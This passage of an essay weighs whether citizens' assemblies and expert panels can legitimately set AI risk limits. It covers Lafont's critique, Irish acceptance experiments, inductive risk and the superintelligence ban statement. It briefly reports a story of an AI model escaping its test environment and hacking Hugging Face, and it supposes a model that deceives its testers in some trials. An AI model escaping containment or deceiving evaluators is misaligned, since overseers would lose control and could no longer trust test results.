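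The missing cases matter more than the 76% that people who promote assemblies like to quote. The share of cases in which authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations would be about 15% if none of the other 234 met that threshold, and about 96% if all of them did. The true share is probably well below 76%, because officials are more likely to keep records of recommendations they acted on and to share them with researchers. The OECD itself advised caution. Even a reliable figure would not show how many of the adopted recommendations the authorities had already planned to carry out.

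*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 individual proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. Authorities were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy, or lacked support inside the municipality. They were more likely to carry out proposals that came from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a budget, or from higher-quality processes.

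The Spanish results closely fit what AI companies have done. Anthropic adopted a principle that cost it little and that nobody on its staff was likely to oppose, and OpenAI clarified a rule it already had. The results also give reason to expect companies to adopt fewer proposals on the questions central to this debate. A proposal to delay a model until it passes a safety test would face all three obstacles found in Spain, because it would be expensive, challenge the company's existing plans and have powerful opponents inside the company.

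The finding about participatory budgeting is more encouraging. Officials have usually set the money aside before anyone makes a proposal, so residents don't have to persuade them to find it afterwards. A company could similarly give a panel a fixed budget for safety research, or the final say over one defined set of default behaviours.

A leader who promises to act on a citizens' assembly's proposals may still reject some of them, as happened after the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, and in June 2020 Macron accepted all but three. He rejected a lower motorway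 speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

By that count the adoption rate was 98%. The government and parliament then weakened many of the measures before they became law. For instance, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban eventually covered only three routes. The government had already made Air France give up such routes as a condition of its rescue during the pandemic, before the convention delivered its final report. An official could count the flight ban as a proposal adopted, a participant could count it as abandoned, and a sceptic could say the convention made no difference to it.

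When the members met again in early 2021 to assess the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. They weren't neutral, because they had spent nine months on the proposals, but they knew better than anyone what they had meant by them. Macron's promise was about as strong as a political promise can be, and he made it on television to people who could quote it back to him. But he didn't say who would decide whether a weakened measure still counted, and no court could enforce the promise.

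## Whether people who took no part have reason to accept the result

The 150 members of the French climate convention studied their subject for nine months, while some 67 million other people in France did not. Every panel creates a similar gap in knowledge between its members and everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this gap is so serious that an assembly's members have no democratic right to decide for the rest.

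### Lafont's objection

*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) argues against giving citizens' assemblies the power to make binding decisions. Supporters say that an assembly *filters* opinion, because its members hear evidence and arguments before they judge, and that it *mirrors* the public, because its members are chosen by lottery. Lafont argues that supporters can't rely on both virtues at once.

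If people should obey an assembly because of its filter, there is no obvious reason to fill it with a cross-section of the public. Specialists would often judge better, and courts make juries more impartial by excluding people who are likely to be biased, even though this makes the jury less like the population. The argument also proves too much, because giving unfiltered opinion so little weight would count against letting the public vote in elections.

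The members' disagreements make it hard to argue that people should obey because the members are like them. On any contested question, some members will have heard the same evidence as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion, and an outsider can't know which side she would have joined. Deliberation also weakens the resemblance, because members who have changed their minds now differ from the public on the question they are deciding. Lafont agrees with the political scientist John Parkinson that they have become more like experts, so presenting their view as the voice of the people would be "usurpation".

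That leaves only *blind deference*, in which people accept a decision without knowing the reasons for it or having any control over those who made it. Lafont thinks this is unwise as well as undemocratic. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a commission, including ordinary citizens, to oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit a horrific crime to win support for harsher penalties. Lafont replies that Europeans resist calls for the death penalty because most of them have a settled view against it. A commission that bypassed the voters would leave them as easy to manipulate as before. Similarly, an assembly's ruling on which AI models companies may release might not survive the first scandal if the public had never thought the question through.

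### The same objection to expert panels

Lafont describes obeying an assembly because of its filter as a more egalitarian version of blind deference to experts. Deferring to an expert panel is blind in the same way, because the 272 Delphi experts could read one another's comments, but someone who sees only the headline has read none of them. An expert panel also lacks an assembly's claim to mirror the public.

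The objection is weaker against a forecast than against a decision, because a person can believe a forecast without obeying anyone. It would be stronger if a law banned any AI model to which a panel gave more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because the panel's estimates would then determine which models companies could sell and everyone else could use. A voter might think the panel accurate and still object that she had no say in choosing the 1% threshold.

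In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. The distinction is useful because fixing one kind may leave another. For example, a panel could publish every comment its members made, and readers would still have no control over its decision.

### Trust that isn't blind

The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil defend assemblies as trusted sources of information. Nobody has time to study every public question, so people already rely on parties, newspapers and well-informed friends. An assembly may be a better guide than any of these, since its members aren't running for office or selling anything. Another of Lafont's critics argues that deference isn't blind when people judge for themselves whom to defer to and how far. The signs of reliability that Goldman and Anderson describe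 could help them make that judgement.

This is convincing for facts but less so for values. As Lafont points out, someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the opposite advice from a chamber of commerce. People choose such advisers because of shared values, but an assembly that represents everybody includes advisers from both sides.

An outsider could partly avoid this problem by looking at the members who started out agreeing with her. Suppose 55 of an assembly's 100 members initially oppose a pause in AI development and 45 support it. After deliberating, 22 opponents and two supporters switch sides, so 65 support a pause. An outsider who opposes it should give more weight to the 22 of 55 opponents who switched than to the final total of 65. Two-fifths of the people who began with her view gave it up, which is a good reason to re-examine the evidence, but three-fifths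 kept it. Deliberative polls collect these figures, but most assemblies don't.

Another reply is to have the assembly advise voters before a public vote. In Oregon, panels of about 20 voters have studied proposed laws and written a short statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and 66% of voters then agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. A vote can also block an assembly's proposal, as in British Columbia in 2005, when 58% supported a new electoral system that needed 60%.

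A vote removes the complaint about control, but it makes people better informed only if the assembly's reasons reach them. Otherwise, as Lafont says, they will decide on the same unfiltered opinions as before. Ireland is an unusually favourable case. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a survey in which about two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that met from 2016 to 2018, and about half could identify basic features such as random selection. Few assemblies on AI have had nearly as much publicity. A referendum also takes months to organise, so it is a poor way to decide whether a company may release a particular model, but it could settle general rules for releasing models.

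Organisers can also publish the assembly's reasons so that outsiders can check them. Lafont replies that people who do this "will be trusting themselves" and no longer the assembly. That seems too strict, because a reader might check three of an assembly's ten factual claims, find them sound, and rely on the rest, as an auditor relies on a sample of receipts. She would still be trusting the assembly, with some evidence for doing so. She can't do this with the Swiss assembly's proposals, because the organisers published no arguments for individual ones.

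Lafont would keep assemblies, and one use she recommends for them is contestation, in which a minority points to an assembly to show that an informed majority might take the minority's side. If an assembly came to support a pause after hearing both sides, campaigners could use the result to demand a wider debate. The result would not give the government the right to impose a pause without that debate.

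### What people on the losing side say

Researchers can measure whether outsiders accept a result, but whether they *should* accept it is a question for argument. Measuring acceptance requires care because people who get what they want tend to call a decision fair, however it was made. Suppose winners always rate a process 8 out of 10 and losers rate it 5. If an assembly finds a policy that pleases 70% of the public instead of 50%, the average rating rises from 6.5 to 7.1, although the ratings within each group stay the same.

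In the winter of 2020–21, Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read a fictional account of how the country had decided, in which the decision always went against the view they had just given. The researchers randomly varied whether an assembly had met, what it had recommended, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both on scales from 0 to 10.

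| Change in the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an assembly, on average | +0.70 | +0.36 |
| Adding an assembly whose advice prevailed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Adding an assembly whose advice parliament or voters rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Holding a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.47 | +1.15 |

Answers varied a lot between people, so even the 0.96 is only 37% of a standard deviation. The referendum had a larger effect than any assembly, perhaps because everyone can vote in a referendum. It made no clear difference whether parliament or the voters overruled the assembly.

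Germann and colleagues conclude that assemblies help mainly when the authorities follow their advice. But every participant in the experiment was on the losing side, so the assembly had always recommended *against* the participant's view when the authorities followed its advice, and had always taken the participant's side when they overruled it. People in the first group learned that fellow citizens who had studied the question disagreed with them, which might make anyone more resigned to losing. The experiment can't separate that effect from approval of a government that follows an assembly's advice.

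If the conclusion is right, it matters in practice, because governments often don't follow assemblies' advice. Germann and colleagues cite a count in which the French government rejected 53% of the climate convention's proposals and modified another 37%, although President Macron had announced only three refusals. In Ireland, holding an assembly and then overruling it did not lower ratings, but another experiment, by van Dijk and Lefevere, found that ignoring an assembly can leave people less satisfied than if it had never met.

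A follow-up with 1,308 Irish residents in late 2022 tested whether people care who sits in an assembly. An assembly that closely matched the population raised fairness ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain fell by roughly half when participants read that graduates were overrepresented by five percentage points. It disappeared when people who had started out on the other side of the issue were overrepresented by 20 points. The Swiss assembly had no quota for opinions about AI, so its organisers couldn't have ruled out this kind of bias.

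### Losing to a simulated crowd

These participants only read about a decision, while the online workers who lost every vote in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues had more to do. About half of them first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. Some workers explored the visualization, a map of other people's likely positions predicted from these interviews, and had to open three profiles with different views.

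The map's effect on willingness to comply with the decisions was 0.34 standard deviations, about half its effect on trust, and could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). The map had no detectable effect on what people thought of the policies. So the losing side trusted the process more and may have become somewhat more willing to comply, while still thinking the decisions were wrong. This is roughly what is meant by losers' consent, which a democracy needs more than agreement.

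The gain in trust was estimated at 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an interview, but only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had invested more in the process and so resented losing more. If so, a display like this may work best on people who have contributed least, which is encouraging for anyone trying to win over outsiders. But even the people who gave no interview had voted, and each of the four groups had fewer than 50 members.

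Another result suggests that questionnaires can overstate how much people learn. People who gave an interview reported learning more about the topics, by 0.47 standard deviations, although the interviewer asked for their opinions and taught them nothing. They may have reported this because reflecting on one's own views can feel like learning.

### News that experts agree

Most people learn what an expert panel concluded from a sentence in the news, so the comparable question is whether hearing that experts agree changes what people think about AI risk. There is little evidence on this, and most of it is about a slightly different question.

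The closest large experiment is about jobs. In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read that experts expected AI to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts hardly changed people's estimates of when job losses would come, or their support for retraining and a basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because it seemed more believable. The experiment did not vary how many experts agreed with the forecast.

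*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) did test messages about scientific agreement, but the agreement was about AI's benefits. In two experiments, the messages made people think that scientists agreed, and those who thought so were more hopeful and more supportive of research. The estimated effect on support was indirect, through the belief that scientists agreed. The experiments randomly assigned the messages but not that belief, so hopeful people may have assumed that scientists shared their hopes.

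AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music. The main poll had about 45 people per argument, so the ranking may be mostly noise.

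A commenter suggested that what looks like a failure to persuade may have been deference to experts. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts should have lowered her estimate. Campaigners who quote a 5% risk to alarm people could be reassuring some of them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) deals with persuasion more than expertise. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while the few self-described experts who changed their estimate all lowered it. The survey had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and they heard arguments as well as credentials.

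Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that a consultancy ran to find effective messages for AI safety. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly persuasive to liberals but not to conservatives. When the next round replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, both groups took catastrophic risks more seriously. The consultancy also changed other parts of the script, so this is weak evidence that the story made the difference. Still, a real incident could plausibly persuade people who distrust the messengers.

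The dataset *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) may provide better evidence. It comes from an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read a warning about AI from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. To test a panel's authority, researchers would also need to vary the quality of the process. They could give one group the Delphi panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities with no source, tell another that 272 experts produced it, and tell a third that many of those experts had volunteered and that the figure includes financial losses. If the second and third groups believed the estimate equally, they would be responding to the number of experts.

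### Why acceptance doesn't establish authority

UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, notes that the public sees climate assemblies as highly legitimate and suggests that such methods can give governments "a strong mandate for bold climate action". High ratings suggest that a government will meet less resistance, which is valuable in itself. But a mandate, in the sense of a right to act, depends on whether the process deserved those ratings.

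People who took no part in an assembly can rate only what they have heard about it. Participants in the Irish study read that an assembly's members were chosen at random and listened to experts. That description would fit both an assembly with a balanced briefing and one whose organiser had quietly left out the best critics, so both would get the same score. Likewise, the map of opinions raised trust in votes whose results Fulay and colleagues had set in advance.

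Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the Irish experiment, adding an assembly raised ratings mainly among people who distrusted politicians. The same assembly would therefore raise ratings less in a country where most people trust their parliament, even though it would be just as fair. A careful panel can also get poor ratings from people who dislike its sponsor.

Surveys are more informative when researchers tell respondents about a process's faults and see how they react. The 2022 follow-up did this and ratings dropped, which shows that people care about representativeness, a relevant ground for accepting a decision. But those participants had exact figures for the bias, while people who hear about a real assembly usually learn only that it was "representative".

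Treating acceptance as the goal also carries a danger. *Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that a government's legitimacy depends on citizens who demand reasons from it, and that assemblies can weaken this demand by serving the authorities. If people hear that an assembly discussed an AI model and so stop asking why a regulator approved it, acceptance will rise, but the regulator will have less reason to explain itself.

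## Whether experts can settle the facts and citizens the values

A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI model needs an estimate of how likely the model is to cause a disaster, and must then decide whether that chance is low enough. Many writers would leave the estimate to experts and the decision to the public. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* quotes the group's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, telling a conference in Brussels that experts can say what is possible, but "we need public deliberation to tell us what's desirable".

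The idea is older than AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace it to Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and that experts who also make the decision are a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and safety organisations now make such decisions because governments have not agreed on a tolerable level of risk. Yet Starr himself went beyond quantifying risk, though only to advise on how much others should accept. He recommended limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death a year per 10,000 people, on the grounds that people accept that much in daily life.

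Some established industries keep the two jobs separate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often American airliners may suffer a catastrophic failure. The limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds don't specify how much risk is acceptable, and the companies choose them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

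### Four tasks for an assembly

The August forum essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides AI governance into four tasks.

| Task | Role for a citizens' assembly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it will bear | Central | The question concerns shared purposes, and there is time to think |
| Diagnose a technical incident | None | The work is urgent and specialised, and sharing the details could be dangerous |
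| Choose an emergency response | Set limits in advance | Officials can act quickly within rules the public has approved |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Central | Members can compare what officials did with accepted norms |

Setting emergency limits in advance is the most useful of these ideas. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may close a data centre for three days on suspicion but need a court order to keep it closed. Officials could then respond quickly and in a way the public had already agreed to.

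Reviewing institutions is harder than Xiyue suggests. Assembly members can't judge whether officials acted reasonably without knowing what went wrong and what the officials could have known, so they would depend on a technical diagnosis. The assembly would need its own technical advisers, because a review based on a diagnosis by the officials under review would be worth little.

Xiyue's main example, the French climate convention, also fits the scheme poorly. President Macron gave the members their target for cutting emissions, and setting that target was the part of the question most like choosing an acceptable level of risk. The members worked out measures to reach it, which took a great deal of technical advice.

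Steingrüber and Baum lean towards mixing expert and public judgement, at least for some settings. Their experts are specialists in ethics, not people who estimate risks, so they are dividing up the value question itself. They break it into finding the reasons that bear on a case, weighing them, and combining them into a verdict. For example, the public might list reasons for and against letting an AI model answer questions about viruses, and ethicists might add one the public had missed, such as the interests of people in other countries. Steingrüber and Baum also mention letting the ethicists veto some of the public's reasons, which would give the ethicists considerable power over the outcome.

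Experts can keep a lot of power even when citizens make the final choice. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes training 100 representative citizens for three months and then having them select three constitutions for AI models, but not draft any. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and the companies that build the models would supply some of the constitutions to choose from.

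### Do experts' disagreements divide this way?

The 2026 Delphi study provides some support for the split. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how vulnerable various groups were to each AI risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They describe the disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks, and the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. More data wouldn't settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for harm done by its customers' AI agents, because that depends on how one thinks about indirect causes and liability.

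The panel's answers also strengthen the public's claim to a say. Members rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers, governments and other governing bodies as the most responsible. If developers create a risk that falls mainly on other people, that is a reason not to let them decide alone how much of it is acceptable.

However, Saeri and colleagues did not test their distinction between empirical and normative disagreement. They could have done so by giving members better evidence and seeing which disagreements shrank. Their question about responsibility also mixed facts with values, because members gave a single rating to cover who ought to act, who was able to act, and who contributed to the harm. A member who rated governments as highly responsible may have meant that governments have a duty to act, or only that they are able to.

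### A limit of 1%

Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe over five years must not exceed 1%, and the government asks experts whether the world is within that limit. The Delphi panel's average estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 12%, even assuming that governments and organisations took pragmatic measures against AI risks. But Saeri and colleagues also report estimates from forecasting tournaments of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, which are well within the limit.

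Part of this gap comes from how each study defined a catastrophe. The tournament estimates were for about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi's scale started at a million and also counted financial and political harm. The same expert could therefore be above the limit under one definition and below it under the other, as these invented figures show.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Her probability | Within the 1% limit? |
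|---|---|---|
| Over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | 12% | No |
| Over a million deaths | 3% | No |
| Over 800 million deaths | 0.2% | Yes |

She believes the same things about the world in every row. Whoever chooses the definition decides whether AI development breaches the limit, by judging which harms matter enough to count. The researchers made that judgement in both the Delphi and the tournaments. They had to, because nobody can estimate the chance of an undefined event, but this meant that experts had settled part of the value question before any citizen saw an estimate. Even adding up harm requires value judgements. Starr noted that, on one way of valuing harm, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total number of days is the same.

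An assembly could choose the definition before the experts make their estimates. It would also have to say what the limit applies to. If each of ten developers may run a 1% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 9.6%. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers tend to judge risks one at a time and say little about the total. Some look only at *marginal* risk, the amount a new model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. If every new model may add a little, the total can keep rising without any company breaking its own rules.

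The method of combining the experts' answers also matters, because a few very high ones can put the mean above the limit and leave the median below it. Someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean. A government that uses the median instead is ignoring how worried the most alarmed experts are, and it should at least say so.

Citizens also need facts to choose a sensible limit on risk. A limit of 1% over five years is about 0.2% a year. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 0.01% per plant per year as unacceptable. An assembly that chose the 1% limit might think it strict, but it would be allowing 20 times that risk, for a far greater harm. The comparison is rough, since AI might bring benefits that no single power station could, but members should hear it before they vote.

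Saeri and colleagues make a judgement of this kind themselves. They write that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and they call for urgent action. They are probably right about the frameworks, but their panel did not say what level of risk was tolerable.

The estimates may also be too uncertain to compare with any limit. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, argue that the likelihood and severity of many emerging AI risks are hard to estimate with confidence. They describe a guide that advises governments to make society less vulnerable, stop harm from spreading and stay able to adapt. Governments can do much of this without a reliable probability, but they still have to decide how much to spend on it and whether some models are too dangerous to release in the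 meantime.

### Value judgements inside the estimate

Experts may have to make value judgements even after everyone has agreed on a definition. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

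Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can supply probabilities, and the people who have to act can combine these with their own view of what is at stake.

Suppose that delaying an AI model does society 1 unit of harm and would prevent a possible catastrophe that does 100. If the chance of the catastrophe is *p*, delay is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 1, so the limit is 1%. People who think the catastrophe is only 20 times as bad as the delay should set their limit at 5%. Both groups can use the same estimate of *p*, and the expert who supplies it doesn't have to know or share their values. If she just called the model "safe", she would be choosing a limit for them.

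Jeffrey's reply is the best defence of the division between experts and citizens, and a good reason to ask experts for probabilities instead of verdicts. But Rudner had anticipated it, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about the probability. That seems right for a person's private opinion, but a published estimate usually depends on many earlier decisions about what to count as evidence.

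Heather Douglas examined such decisions in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her cases concerns dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers on different occasions reported different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. The pathologists have to decide how to count the doubtful cases before anyone can calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless chemical, and leaving them out makes it more likely that regulators will miss a dangerous one.

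People who test AI models face the same problem. Suppose a model clearly deceives its testers in 10 trials out of 1,000, and in another 20 it may have deceived them or may just have made a mistake. The rate of deception is 1% if the testers count only the clear cases and 3% if they also count the doubtful ones. If the limit for release is 2%, their choice determines whether the company can release the model. They should publish both figures, but ten such choices with two options each would produce 1,024 possible results, too many to report.

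In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not replace it. For example, a tester may count doubtful cases as deception because missing real deception would be so harmful, but she may not conclude that a model is honest because her employer needs to sell it.

Her rule allows the public a role in work that looks purely technical. An assembly can't read 1,000 transcripts, but it could decide beforehand whether testers should include doubtful cases, since that depends on which mistake is worse. Testers would have to identify the few decisions that most affect the result and explain them in plain language.

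### What limits the public has set

Public processes since 2025 have produced preferences about the uses of AI rather than numerical limits. Stanford FSI reports that participants in a forum on AI agents favoured using them for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, though open to these with safeguards such as privacy protections or user control. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's national poll in October 2025 focused on proposals in Colorado's AI law. The following month, the Swiss assembly asked for limits on AI's power to decide for itself but did not specify them. Participants in the better-known processes do not seem to have said what chance of a catastrophe they would accept. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who want the public to help set thresholds, and Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to help pace AI development, but these are still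 proposals.

Companies have little reason to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Almost any limit an assembly chose would be awkward for a company whose head had given that estimate.

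### Who would certify that superintelligence is safe?

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute released a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the project had "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't say who would decide whether either condition had been met.

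The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members, could vote on the scientific condition. If consensus meant 90% agreement, five dissenters could keep the ban in place, whereas at 75% it would take eleven. But a vote wouldn't remove the value judgement in the word "safely". All 40 members might agree that a superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether that was safe. Somebody would first have to tell them how much risk was acceptable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one of the signatories, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Deciding what is "adequate" requires the same value judgement.

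A poll would be the cheapest way to test public support. According to Hardin, the institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If he got this by subtracting the 5%, his claim doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who wanted only light regulation or had no opinion. The institute also campaigns for a ban, so it would be a poor choice to certify that the public no longer wants one.

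The word "strong" also needs a numerical threshold. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. A two-thirds threshold would therefore require nearly everyone else to agree, and a three-quarters threshold would require some of the 30% to change their minds. An American poll also can't show whether people in other countries accept a risk that they would share. Referendums would test consent better, and assemblies could help decide what to ask voters, but dozens of governments would have to organise the referendums.

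Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, discusses its critics in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the conditions for lifting the ban were included to win over people like Ball. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of publishing a short statement, but it doesn't help much with the conditions, because they require a scientific consensus, which a parliament can't create by law the way it can set the age at which childhood ends.

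Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that shows what such a ban might look like. They leave open the details of how it would end. Their possible conditions include several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that the methods work. They don't include public support. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, so those two governments would presumably decide when experts agreed and when to lift the restrictions. The draft is realistic about which countries could enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues could easily add a requirement for public approval, but they would then have to persuade both governments to accept it.
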